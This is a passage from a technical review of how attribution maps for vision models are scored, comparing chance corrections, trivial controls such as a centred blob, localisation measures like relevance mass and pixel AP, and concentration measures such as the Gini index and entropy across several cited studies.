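One correction divides the score by the area share, so that a uniform map gets 1. The other subtracts the area share, so that a uniform map gets 0, and evaluators often rescale the result by dividing it by 1 minus the area share. These corrections can disagree about which of two results is better:

| | Small target | Large target |
|---|---|---|
| Area share | 0.05 | 0.50 |
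| Raw score | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Score divided by area share | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Highest possible value after dividing | 20 | 2 |
| Score minus area share | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Score minus area share, rescaled | 0.16 | 0.60 |

Division favours small targets because even a perfect map of a large target can't get a high ratio. Subtraction alone also caps the score for large targets, at 0.50 in this example. Rescaling removes the cap but magnifies small differences when the target fills most of the image. At an area share of 0.90, a raw change of 0.05 becomes 0.50, and a map with all its relevance outside the target scores −9.

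For a single image, none of these corrections changes which of two maps scores higher. When scores are averaged over several images, subtraction lowers every method's average by the same amount, so the order of the methods stays the same. Division gives more weight to images with small targets and can reverse the order. Suppose method A scores 0.20 on the small target and 0.60 on the large one, while method B scores 0.10 and 0.80. B has the higher raw average, 0.45 against 0.40, but A has the higher average ratio, 2.6 against 1.8.

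Han and Kim (2026) report in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* that correction is not standard practice in medical imaging. They observe that researchers compare overlap with an area ratio, if with anything.

### Measuring chance with random maps

Han and Kim argue that even the area ratio is the wrong baseline. They study networks that use 32-frame ultrasound clips to estimate ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that is pumped out with each beat. Experts had traced the ventricle in two frames of each clip. Han and Kim threshold each attribution map at its 70th percentile and compute what fraction of the remainder lies inside the tracing.

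The chance level is the average score of random maps generated for each case, with the same support (the area a map can occupy), thresholding rule and scoring as the real maps. It is 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles take up a smaller share of the frame.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the network imposes a spatial structure on real maps, so an uninformative map is not uniform. This cannot be the whole reason, because if random maps select cells evenly across the frame, their expected overlap is the share of target cells in the frame, however many cells the threshold keeps.

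The grid can also change the target. Han and Kim convert each tracing to a seven-by-seven grid and count a cell as ventricle if the tracing covers more than 20% of it. For example, a ventricle that fills three cells and a quarter of each of four others has an area of four cells, or 8% of the frame, but counts as seven cells, or 14%, on the grid. Han and Kim do not report how much of the frame the original tracings cover, so the size of this gap in their data is unknown.

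Measuring chance separately for each group changes which group scores higher. With separate chance levels, the maps from Han and Kim's convolutional network scored 4.20 times chance on adults and 4.71 times chance on children. Dividing both scores by the adult chance level would have put the children's figure at roughly 3.6, below the adults'.

To test how much the network depended on the ventricle, the researchers filled it with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image and compared the effect with that of replacing a control region of the same size. Replacing the ventricle moved the prediction 6.0 times as much as replacing the control region in adults, but only 3.4 times as much in children. The ratio to chance also has a higher ceiling in children, about 8.1 compared with 6.1 in adults, because their chance level is lower. The higher ratio in children therefore did not mean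 that the network depended more on the ventricle.

The correction also understated the gap between two networks. A video transformer scored 3.55 times chance on adults, which made the convolutional network look only 18% better. In the replacement test, the transformer scored 2.0 and the convolutional network scored 6.0. The convolutional network's maps still overlapped the ventricle at 2.42 times chance in the adult cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region affected its prediction.

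The transformer's three training runs had overlaps of 0.465, 0.520 and 0.505. Their average is 3.0 times the adult chance level, not 3.55. Averaging the ratios for individual cases could produce the higher figure, since small ventricles would count for more, but Han and Kim do not describe doing this.

Kuturin and colleagues' random-noise control also gives a measured chance level, which varies with the scoring procedure. Their 368 edits cover 12.1% of the photograph on average. Noise had a relevance mass of 0.124 before they corrected the placement of the maps and 0.172 afterwards. Averaging within each scene first, so that every scene counted equally, raised it to 0.208, which implies that scenes with many edits tended to have smaller ones. If a reader used the median edit size, 8.4% of the frame, as the chance level, this scene-averaged noise score would appear to be 2.5 times chance.

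### A centred blob and an edge map

Random noise is a weak control if targets tend to appear in particular places. Photographers usually put their subject near the middle, so a map that always highlights the middle can score well without using the model or even looking at the image. Kuturin and colleagues' centred blob is such a map. Their three trivial controls scored as follows in the main run:

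| Control | Pixel AP | Relevance mass | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Centred blob | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| Image edges | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |

The blob has 2.7 times the pixel AP of noise but only 1.3 times the relevance mass. The blob is a Gaussian whose scores are highest at the centre and fall smoothly towards the corners. It ranks central pixels first, which is all that pixel AP requires, but it spreads its relevance widely.

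The effect can be calculated. Kuturin and colleagues set the blob's width parameter to 0.35. If this is the standard deviation as a fraction of the square's side, the score is 1 at the centre, 0.36 at the middle of each side and 0.13 in the corners. The average over the square is 0.55. A target's relevance mass is:

relevance mass = area share × (average score in the target / average score in the image)

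The blob's scores average 0.55 over the whole image, and no target can have an average score above 1. The blob's relevance mass therefore can't exceed 1/0.55 (about 1.8) times the target's share of the image area, wherever the target lies. If a round target sits exactly in the centre and covers 10% of the image, every target pixel outranks every background pixel, so the pixel AP is 1, but the relevance mass is only 0.17.

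A narrower blob would rank the pixels in the same order. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the pixel AP for the round target is still 1, but the relevance mass rises to 0.80. The 0.216 in the table therefore depends on the width Kuturin and colleagues chose, and another width might have produced a stronger control for relevance mass. The blob's pixel AP does not depend on the width, as long as the scores are precise enough to avoid ties.

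The edge map has a lower pixel AP than the blob but a higher relevance mass, probably because edge strength is very uneven. A few strong outlines can account for much of the total, and an inserted object adds its own outline. But the object's smooth interior has weak edges, so many target pixels rank low.

In this run, a method therefore has to beat the blob on pixel AP and the edge map on relevance mass, both of which score much higher than noise. A map with a pixel AP of 0.40 would score more than twice as high as noise but still lower than the blob. The best pixel AP for an attribution method, 0.466, is level with the blob's. However, neither the blob nor the edge map beats noise in the deletion test.

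The strongest control can also change between runs. The edge map has the highest pointing game score in the table, but the blob led by 0.680 to 0.660 in the earlier benchmark of 100 edited photographs. An evaluator who includes only one of them may be comparing attribution methods against the weaker control.

### Small and large edits

The blob's advantage depends heavily on the size of the target. A square target that covers more than a quarter of a square image must include the image's centre, because each of its sides is more than half as long as the image's. A square target that covers 4% of the image and is placed at random within it includes the centre one time in sixteen.

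Kuturin and colleagues split their 368 edits into size groups that they had fixed in advance. They then compared the blob with region_ensemble, their map that merges three others and follows superpixels. The maps come from the first-fix detector, and the differences below are averages over scenes:

| Share of the photograph edited | Edits | Scenes | Pixel AP of region_ensemble minus blob | 95% interval |
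|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 4 | 4 | −0.025 | −0.074 to 0.011 |
| 1% to 5% | 101 | 71 | +0.098 | 0.026 to 0.169 |
| 5% to 15% | 165 | 113 | −0.031 | −0.087 to 0.028 |
| 15% to 35% | 82 | 80 | −0.072 | −0.125 to −0.023 |
| Over 35% | 16 | 16 | −0.160 | −0.238 to −0.093 |

The blob's pixel AP is 0.310 on edits of 1% to 5% and 0.884 on those over 35%. Part of this rise comes from the area share, since a uniform map also scores higher on large targets. Position matters too, since the rescaled scores still rise from 0.27 to 0.77, using area shares of 0.05 and 0.50 as rough values for the two groups.

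Over the whole set, region_ensemble and the blob are nearly level, at 0.483 and 0.501. But region_ensemble clearly wins on small edits and clearly loses on large ones, so a set with a different mix of sizes could favour either map. In the main run, which used the selected detector, region_ensemble also scored higher on 58 small edits (0.336 against the blob's 0.290) and lower on the 8 largest (0.743 against 0.925). The researchers give no intervals for these comparisons.

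Kuturin and colleagues consider small edits both harder and more realistic, and this is the only size group in which one of their methods beats the strongest control on pixel AP. However, the result applies mainly to inserted objects, because the tool that inserts them produced 78 of the 101 small edits. That tool also changed pixels outside the requested region most often, so the masks are least reliable for its edits.

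### The centre baseline in weakly supervised localisation

Researchers who study where people look in photographs have long corrected for a bias towards the centre. Choe and colleagues, who introduced pixel AP in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, applied a similar check to models that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. They scored a centred Gaussian blob alongside six trained methods: class activation mapping (CAM) and five later attempts to improve on it.

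After giving every method the same amount of labelled data for tuning, the researchers found that the five later methods' average scores ranged from 1.1 points below CAM's to 0.2 points above it. The blob scored fairly close to all of them. On a set of bird photographs, 66% of the models trained with randomly chosen settings did worse than the blob. The researchers suspect this is because every image in the set contains a bird, so a model can tell the species apart using only part of the bird.

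Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, an extended version of the same work, repeated the comparison with revised measures. They counted a predicted box as correct at three levels of overlap instead of one, and scored the bird photographs by pixel AP instead of by boxes. They also evaluated each model at the end of training, not at its best point. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over three network architectures for CAM:

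| Dataset | Blob, first version | CAM, first version | Blob, extended version | CAM, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.5 | 63.5 | 48.9 | 62.4 |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.7 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 70.8 |
| OpenImages | 45.8 | 59.1 | 46.7 | 60.5 |

In the first version, the blob reaches 77% to 87% of CAM's score, so much of a typical score requires no learning. But CAM still beats the blob by 9 to 13 points there, and by 13 to 15 points in the extended version. Kuturin and colleagues therefore go further than the figures support when they cite the first version as showing that a centre prior "largely explained" weakly supervised localisation. The lack of progress after CAM is a separate finding. Choe and colleagues argue that unequal tuning and fixed thresholds made later methods' improvements look larger in earlier papers than they were.

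Both versions state that the blob's width affects neither pixel AP nor the box score. This holds for the box score only if the evaluator can choose any threshold. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) points out that evaluators search a fixed grid of thresholds. Each width then produces a different set of candidate boxes and a different score, so a box score for a centred blob is reproducible only if the width is published with it. That paper re-implemented the baseline with a standard deviation of a quarter of the image's width.

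## Where the measures rank attribution methods differently

Relevance mass and pixel AP can rank the same methods in opposite orders. The clearest example comes from three maps that Kuturin and colleagues designed.

### Three regional maps on 368 edited photographs

The researchers scored the three maps on all 368 edited photographs, using the first-fix detector. The table gives averages in which every scene counts equally, with 95% intervals from resampling scenes:

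| Map | Relevance mass | Pixel AP |
|---|---|---|
| compact_region | 0.443 (0.396 to 0.488) | 0.337 (0.308 to 0.366) |
| object_region | 0.321 (0.288 to 0.356) | 0.357 (0.329 to 0.387) |
| region_ensemble | 0.268 (0.243 to 0.294) | 0.483 (0.450 to 0.516) |

Pixel AP ranks the methods in the reverse of their order by relevance mass. The intervals for compact_region and region_ensemble do not overlap on either measure, so the choice of scenes is unlikely to explain the reversal. The pixel AP scores of compact_region and object_region are too close to tell which is higher. In 14 of the 217 scenes, compact_region returned no usable map, but counting those scenes as zero would only lower its scores to about 0.41 and 0.32.

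The reversal follows from how the maps are built. object_region blurs one superpixel at a time and records how far the detector's raw score falls, so every pixel in a superpixel gets the same relevance. compact_region searches for a single connected region, trying area limits from 5% to 30% of the crop and keeping the smallest one that achieves 80% of the largest effect. region_ensemble combines these two maps with a third, patch_anomaly, and then gives each superpixel one value. patch_anomaly scores each patch by how far its encoder features lie from the image's average.

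Suppose compact_region's map has only two levels, with equal relevance inside the chosen region and none outside. If a fraction p of that region lies in the target, the relevance mass is p. If the region covers a fraction r of the target, and a is the area share, then:

pixel AP = r × p + (1 − r) × a

Random noise scored about 0.21 on both measures in this run, which gives a rough value for a. With p at 0.443 and pixel AP at 0.337, r is about 0.55. The region would then cover 26% of the crop, which is within the method's limits. The estimate is approximate because it applies averages over many scenes to a formula for one image, but it shows how a map can score highest on relevance mass while leaving nearly half of the edit unmarked.

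region_ensemble has the opposite profile. It grades superpixels across the whole crop, so it can rank one part of an edit above the background even if another part scores higher still. But patch_anomaly also gives relevance to unusual-looking patches outside the edit, and that relevance counts in the denominator of relevance mass.

The first-fix detector recognised only 20 of the 368 edits in this run. Most of these maps therefore show what led the detector to score an edited photograph as genuine, which is a reason to check whether the ranking holds for a detector that recognises more of the edits.

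### Fourteen methods on the selected detector

The main run used the selected detector and 200 of the same photographs. The table omits the trivial controls and RISE, which was scored on five photographs. The team's own methods also include pool_occlusion and pool_decomposition, which estimate how much each patch contributes to the encoder's pooled features.

| Method | Relevance mass | Rank | Pixel AP | Rank |
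|---|---|---|---|---|
| occlusion | 0.287 | 1 | 0.256 | 7 |
| raw attention | 0.280 | 2 | 0.387 | 3 |
| compact_region | 0.268 | 3 | 0.272 | 6 |
| object_region | 0.266 | 4 | 0.424 | 2 |
| region_ensemble | 0.226 | 5= | 0.466 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.226 | 5= | 0.197 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 7 | 0.180 | 10 |
| pool_occlusion | 0.203 | 8 | 0.174 | 11 |
| attention rollout | 0.195 | 9 | 0.360 | 4 |
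| patch_anomaly | 0.191 | 10 | 0.326 | 5 |
| pool_decomposition | 0.179 | 11 | 0.138 | 13 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.161 | 12 | 0.183 | 9 |
| LayerCAM | 0.140 | 13 | 0.164 | 12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 14 | 0.112 | 14 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from these averages, is 0.65 for the fourteen methods and 0.63 if the centred blob and the edge map are included. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. Kuturin and colleagues do not report a correlation between the measures.

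This moderate agreement comes mostly from the weaker maps. The rank correlation is 0.81 among the eight of the sixteen maps with the lowest pixel AP, compared with 0.05 among the eight with the highest. Splitting the maps by relevance mass instead gives about 0.5 for the lower half and −0.4 for the upper half. Eight maps are too few for precise values, and restricting the range tends to weaken a correlation. Still, the two measures agree much better about which maps are poor than about which is best, and evaluators usually want to find the best one.

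Occlusion, which scores 576 patches by blurring them one at a time, shows the split most clearly. It ranks first on relevance mass and seventh on pixel AP. A simple hypothetical map would get about the same scores on both. The scores for random noise imply that the edits cover about 17% of the crop on average. If a map ranked 7% of the edited area first, or about seven patches, and ordered all the other patches at random, its pixel AP would be about 0.26. If those seven patches also held 15% of the positive relevance and the rest were spread evenly, its relevance mass would be about 0.29. Occlusion's highest pixel falls inside the edit in 60.5% of the photographs, which is consistent with a few well-placed peaks and a poorly ordered remainder, though other maps could produce the same averages.

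SmoothGrad and region_ensemble have the same relevance mass to three decimals, but region_ensemble's pixel AP is 2.4 times SmoothGrad's. Raw attention and attention rollout are closer on pixel AP (0.387 and 0.360) than on relevance mass (0.280 and 0.195). Raw attention uses only the last layer's weights, whereas rollout multiplies the weights of all layers, which probably spreads relevance over more patches while preserving much of their ranking.

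The run also includes the three ingredients of region_ensemble. The ensemble's pixel AP of 0.466 is higher than any of theirs, but its relevance mass of 0.226 is below their average of 0.242. Averaging maps would tend to produce this pattern. When non-negative maps of one image are averaged, the relevance mass of the result is a weighted average of the ingredients' relevance masses, so it can't exceed the highest of them, whereas pixel AP can.

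Combining maps whose mistakes fall on different pixels can improve the pixel ranking without improving relevance mass. In an example with two target pixels and two background pixels, the first map gives 0.5 and 0.2 to the target pixels and 0.3 and 0 to the background pixels. The second map swaps the values within each pair, giving 0.2 and 0.5 to the target pixels and 0 and 0.3 to the background pixels. Each map has a relevance mass of 0.70 and a pixel AP of 0.83. Their average gives 0.35 to both target pixels and 0.15 to both background pixels, so relevance mass is still 0.70 but pixel AP rises to 1.

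compact_region's large lead on relevance mass did not carry over to the selected detector. Counting every photograph equally, it scored 0.402 on the first-fix detector and 0.268 here, while random noise hardly moved, from 0.172 to 0.168. A different mix of edit sizes is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The order at the top also changed for other methods. In the earlier benchmark of 100 photographs on the first-fix detector, raw attention led occlusion on relevance mass by 0.296 to 0.272.

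The researchers give intervals for pixel AP in the main run but not for relevance mass, so occlusion's lead of 0.007 over raw attention may be noise. The gap in pixel AP between occlusion (0.231 to 0.280) and region_ensemble (0.425 to 0.506) is much too large to be noise. A team choosing a method by relevance mass would pick occlusion, which takes 45 seconds per photograph, while a team choosing by pixel AP would pick region_ensemble, which takes 12 seconds.

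### Relevance mass and rank accuracy on artificial scenes

In 2020, Arras and colleagues found that relevance mass and rank accuracy agreed much more closely. Their network answered questions about artificial scenes and had only four convolutional layers, so the results are mainly of historical interest rather than a guide to methods for current models. The table covers single-object questions that the network answered correctly. The last two columns include only objects larger than 1,000 pixels (about 6% of the image).

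| Method | Relevance mass | Rank accuracy | Relevance mass, large objects | Rank accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
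| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

LRP leads on both measures. It passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to each neuron's contribution. The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from the table, is 0.94 over all objects. Arras and colleagues took this kind of agreement as a sign that both measures are suitable for judging explanations.

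The methods here differ far more in quality than those in Kuturin and colleagues' main run, where relevance mass ranges only from 0.084 to 0.287, compared with 0.09 to 0.85 here. Two measures are more likely to agree when the differences between methods are large. Rank accuracy also uses a single cutoff, unlike pixel AP, so its high agreement with relevance mass does not imply that pixel AP would agree with relevance mass as closely.

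Pooling also widens the gap between the columns. Squaring the channel scores and summing them gave the best relevance mass, in some cases after setting negative scores to zero. Taking the largest absolute score among the three channels gave the best rank accuracy. Squaring non-negative scores keeps their order but gives the largest ones a greater share of the total. In the earlier 100-pixel example, squaring every score would raise relevance mass from 0.238 to 0.427 and leave rank accuracy at 0.5.

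For large objects, the rank correlation falls to 0.78. The plain gradient scores higher than Guided Backprop on relevance mass (0.82 against 0.76) but lower on rank accuracy (0.55 against 0.63). The measures disagree more when the mask covers every object in the scene. SmoothGrad then scores higher than Grad-CAM on relevance mass (0.73 against 0.32) but lower on rank accuracy (0.34 against 0.39). SmoothGrad puts most of its relevance on objects, but many of its top K pixels are in the background and have little relevance each.

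Arras and colleagues also found that relevance mass varied more from image to image than rank accuracy did. For SmoothGrad on single objects, the standard deviations were 0.33 and 0.19. They explain that a few background pixels with extreme scores can change relevance mass greatly but take up only a few places in the ranking.

A method's settings could matter more than the choice of measure. Integrated Gradients scored 0.27 on both measures with a black baseline image, while the published scores of 0.71 and 0.53 used a baseline filled with the average colour of the training images. A black baseline would have dropped the method from third place to below the plain gradient on either measure.

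### Ranking models instead of methods

An evaluator can also keep the attribution method fixed and compare models, as Cedro and Chlebus did in May 2026 to test whether larger vision models produce better-localised maps. Their eleven networks, which range from 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters, are ResNets, DenseNets (both convolutional) and vision transformers. They trained each network three times on each of the three datasets, then generated maps with five attribution methods for 200 test images per training run. They measured localisation with rank accuracy and Dual-Polarity Precision, which scores positive and negative relevance separately.

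Network size made little consistent difference. Of 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes in the same family, 42 were statistically significant, and the largest network ranked first in 11 of those. The families contain two to four sizes, so a random order would put the largest first in a quarter to a half of comparisons, or roughly 11 to 21 of the 42. Most of the differences were negligible or small. The tests treat images as the units, and each network had only three training runs, so some of the significant differences may reflect particular runs rather than size.

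Networks pretrained on another dataset scored higher than those without pretraining in 15 of the 30 significant comparisons, out of 60 in total. However, 14 of those 30 involve a pretrained DenseNet that failed to converge on two of the datasets. Excluding them still leaves an even split, 8 to 8, but the results differ between the two remaining kinds of pretraining. Pretraining on ordinary photographs improved the ResNet's maps in 8 of 12 significant comparisons, including all four on pet photographs. Pretraining on chest X-rays improved the DenseNet's maps in none of the four significant comparisons on collapsed-lung X-rays.

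How closely the two measures agreed depended on the attribution method. Grad-CAM has no negative relevance, so its Dual-Polarity Precision is half its relevance mass and ranks the networks in the same order. For Grad-CAM, the rank correlation between Dual-Polarity Precision and rank accuracy across the eleven networks, calculated from the published averages, is 0.97 on the COVID X-rays and 0.99 on the pet photographs. The correlation on the COVID X-rays is 0.83 for feature permutation, which swaps patches between images and measures the effect on the model's performance.

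For plain gradient maps on the same X-rays, the correlation is about −0.6. Of the eleven networks, one DenseNet has the highest rank accuracy (0.296) and the lowest Dual-Polarity Precision (0.495), while the pretrained ResNet has the lowest rank accuracy (0.247) and the highest Dual-Polarity Precision (0.500). Dual-Polarity Precision varies by only 0.005 across the networks, so its ranking has little practical meaning. Some of these tiny differences are still statistically significant, and the study's count of significant comparisons weights them the same as far larger ones.

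On the collapsed-lung X-rays, rank accuracy was between 0.009 and 0.033 for every network and method, although the networks classified the images fairly well. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on evidence outside the marked regions, and acknowledge that the small masks can also lower the scores. The masks cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so a random map would score about 0.014. The highest X-ray score is more than twice that, while the best score on pet photographs, 0.458, is only 1.5 times the share of the image area that the pets cover, 0.297. The low raw scores therefore do not show that the maps did worse relative to chance on X-rays than on pets.

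### Training a model for relevance mass

Researchers can also train a network for localisation by adding a loss term that penalizes attribution maps for highlighting the wrong region, a technique called model guidance. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) compared several such losses on two photo datasets, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, using bounding boxes as targets. They also tested guidance with boxes on only 1% of the images and with overly coarse boxes. Models trained with one of the losses, called the Energy loss, focused on the object's own features even though the boxes also contained background.

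A loss that rewards the share of positive relevance inside the box, as the energy-based pointing game does, could produce this result. Suppose the object covers 60 of the 100 pixels in a box. One map gives a relevance of 1 to the object's pixels and 0 to everything else, while another gives 1 to every pixel in the box and 0 outside it. Both have a relevance mass of 1 measured against the box, so they have the same loss. The model can then keep its relevance on the object, where most of the evidence for the class is likely to be.

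An L1 loss, which adds up the absolute differences between the map and the box, would favor the map that fills the box. That map has no error, while the map that marks only the object differs from the box at 40 pixels. Intersection over union with the box also favors the map that fills it, by 1 to 0.60. Training with an L1 loss should therefore raise overlap with the box by pushing relevance onto the background in the box's corners. If the evaluator then replaced the box with the object's outline, the relevance mass of the map that fills the box would fall to 0.60, while the map that marks only the object would still score 1.

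## Measuring concentration without a target region

Unlike relevance mass and pixel AP, concentration measures need no target mask. Most depend on how unevenly relevance is distributed among the pixels, not on where it falls in the image.

### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to attribution maps. The evaluator takes the absolute value of every score and sorts the N values from the smallest, c(1), to the largest, c(N):

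Gini = 1 − 2 × sum over k of [c(k) / total] × [(N − k + 0.5) / N]

The last bracket is close to 1 for the faintest pixel and close to 0 for the brightest, so relevance in faint pixels lowers the index most. A uniform map scores 0, and a map with only one nonzero pixel scores 1 − 1/N, which is 0.99 for 100 pixels. Chalasani and colleagues give this second value as 1.0.

The Gini index can also be computed from a graph. If the evaluator adds up relevance from the least relevant pixel to the most relevant and plots the running share of the total, a uniform map gives a diagonal line and any other map gives a curve below it. The index is twice the area between the line and the curve. The supplement by Chalasani and colleagues omits the factor of two, so code based on it would return half the correct value.

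The case for using this index comes from signal processing. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, most of them borrowed from the study of wealth:

- Moving wealth from a richer person to a poorer one lowers the score.
- Multiplying everyone's wealth by the same number changes nothing.
- Giving everyone the same extra amount lowers the score.
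- Duplicating the whole population changes nothing.
- Making one person extremely rich raises the score.
- Adding people who own nothing raises the score.

Only the Gini index met all six. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the 2009 journal version also lists the pq-mean as meeting all six.

Some of these properties make it easy to raise a map's score without improving the map. The 100-pixel example from the earlier sections has a Gini index of 0.29. Subtracting its lowest value, 0.2, from every pixel raises the index to 0.79. Squaring the original values instead raises it to 0.60, and adding a border of 100 pixels with no relevance raises it to 0.64. None of these changes alters the ranking of the original pixels.

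### Entropy

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, call their measure complexity. They divide each pixel's absolute relevance by the total, which gives a share p for each pixel, and compute the entropy of the shares:

complexity = −(sum over pixels of p × ln p)

A pixel with no relevance adds nothing to the entropy sum. Complexity is 0 when one pixel holds all the relevance and ln N when all N pixels hold the same amount, so lower values mean a more concentrated map. Raising e to the power of the complexity gives the number of pixels sharing the relevance equally that would have the same entropy.

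Entropy fails two of the six criteria, because adding blank pixels leaves it unchanged and duplicating every pixel raises it. The second failure affects coarse maps that are enlarged to image size. A seven-by-seven Grad-CAM grid has an entropy of at most ln 49, or 3.89. Copying each cell into a 32-by-32 block of pixels raises the entropy by ln 1024, or 6.93, without adding information. Entropies are therefore comparable only between maps on the same grid.

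Combining maps can also raise their entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two features, in which one explanation puts all its relevance on the first feature and the other puts all of it on the second. Each explanation has an entropy of 0, but their average has the maximum, ln 2. The researchers therefore designed a procedure that moves from the individual explanations towards their average, and from the average towards each explanation, taking only steps that lower the entropy.

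### Mass@1/2 and contiguity

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that are easier to picture. One of them, Mass@1/2, is the smallest fraction of cells that together hold at least half of the map's absolute relevance. The evaluator finds it by adding up the absolute scores, from the highest down, until they reach half the total. A uniform map scores 0.5, and lower values mean more concentration. Mass@1/2 corresponds to a single point on the Gini curve, so it does not change if relevance moves between two cells that both stay within the top half.

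Contiguity measures whether the strongest cells lie together. The evaluator selects the highest-scoring sixteenth of the cells and computes the fraction of them that have at least one selected neighbour. A solid block scores 1.00, but so do pairs of adjacent cells scattered across the image, because each cell needs only one neighbour.

### Moving relevance off the target

The table shows how the 100-pixel example changes when the evaluator keeps only the 20 highest-scored pixels, as an 80% display floor would. In the last column, the five target pixels among those 20 have swapped values with five blank background pixels.

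| Measure | Full map | Top 20 pixels | Top 20, moved off the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Entropy | 4.42 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Mass@1/2 | 24% | 9% | 9% |
| Relevance mass | 0.238 | 0.357 | 0 |

Keeping only the 20 brightest pixels and blanking the other 80 makes the map look far more concentrated by all three measures. In the full map, those 20 pixels hold 14.0 of the 31.5 total relevance, and it takes 24 pixels to reach half the total. After blanking, half the total is only 7.0, and nine pixels are enough to reach it.

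The swap removes all relevance from the target but changes no concentration score. Hurley and Rickard require this of any sparsity measure, because the order of the values should not matter. Contiguity does depend on how the cells are arranged, but it would also stay the same if a whole bright patch moved from the target to an empty corner.

### Concentration in video maps

Trędowicz and colleagues developed READ, an attribution method for video classifiers that process the patches of a clip in sequence and accumulate them in a running state. READ splits the state that the classifier finally uses into contributions from each patch of each frame. They compared it with MambaLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to the same kind of network, and with two older methods. The ranges cover three video datasets:

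| Map | Mass@1/2 | Contiguity |
|---|---|---|
| READ | 1.9–2.8% | 0.86–0.90 |
| MambaLRP | 6.6–8.6% | 0.81–0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.8–12.2% | 0.45–0.51 |
| Layer-CAM | 17.3–17.6% | 0.72–0.77 |
| Random noise | 29.3% | 0.21 |
| Fixed centre map | 36.4% | 1.00 |

A clip of 16 frames has 3,136 cells, so 1.9% is about 60 cells, or fewer than four per frame. MambaLRP's figure on the same dataset is 6.6%, or about 207 cells.

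The centre map gets a perfect contiguity score even though it does not depend on the video, the model or the class. Trędowicz and colleagues cite this result when they caution that the two measures "do not establish faithfulness".

The controls' Mass@1/2 is not a useful baseline either, because it depends on how the evaluator builds the controls. Noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives 29.3% in theory, which matches the table. Noise with a few extreme values would be much more concentrated, and so would a narrower centre map. A map with one nonzero cell in the middle of one frame would score 0.03%, which no attribution method could beat. Comparing a method with the best trivial control makes sense for relevance mass or pixel AP, but not for concentration.

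READ's low values also come partly from processing. It keeps only the 96 internal channels with the largest weights in each block of the network, then reduces the score of any cell whose contributions cancel. To do this, it divides the absolute value of the cell's summed contributions by the sum of their absolute values, squares the result, and multiplies the score by it. A cell with contributions of +3 and −1 has a sum of 2 and a factor of (2/4)², so its score falls from 2 to 0.5. A cell with a single contribution of +2 keeps its score of 2. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the sparsity of their maps to these two steps.

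READ's more concentrated maps scored higher than MambaLRP's on relevance mass but lower on two localisation measures that depend on the order of the cells. On 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects, READ placed 86% of its positive relevance inside the boxes, compared with 81% for MambaLRP and 49% for random noise. But its highest-scored cell fell inside a box in 81% of frames, against 90% for MambaLRP, and the overlap between the boxes and the top quarter of cells was 0.33, against 0.35. The same pattern held for three sizes of the model.

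### The case for short explanations

People want concentrated maps mainly because they are easier to read. Bhatt and colleagues argue that humans can't process much information at once, so an explanation should use few features. They accept that an explanation using every feature may be faithful, but consider it too hard to understand when there are many. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) gives the same reason for measuring entropy. Chalasani and colleagues give the example of a loan decision, which customers, data scientists and regulators all want explained in simple terms.

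This is a good argument for short explanations, but it does not establish that entropy or the Gini index measures how easy a map is to read. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers want from explanations, warns that the entropy definition may not match how people think of complexity. Fifty isolated pixels have lower entropy than the filled outline of a horse, yet most viewers would find the horse easier to read. Measuring contiguity partly addresses this problem.

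Chalasani and colleagues' definition of sparseness also requires irrelevant or weakly relevant features to receive negligible scores. The Gini index can show that many scores are small, but not that the features behind them are irrelevant.

The review describes an alternative by Nguyen and Martínez, effective complexity, that does use the model. It is the smallest number of important features an evaluator must keep for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance. A map can't get a low value just by leaving out pixels the model needs, because the loss would then exceed the tolerance. But the evaluator has to run the model again and choose the tolerance and a way to remove features.

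### Sparser maps from adversarial training

Researchers can also get concentrated maps by changing the model. Adversarial training replaces each training example with the version that most increases the model's loss, within a limit ε on how much any feature may change. Chalasani and colleagues adopted the Gini index while studying adversarial training, which they found produced sparser maps.

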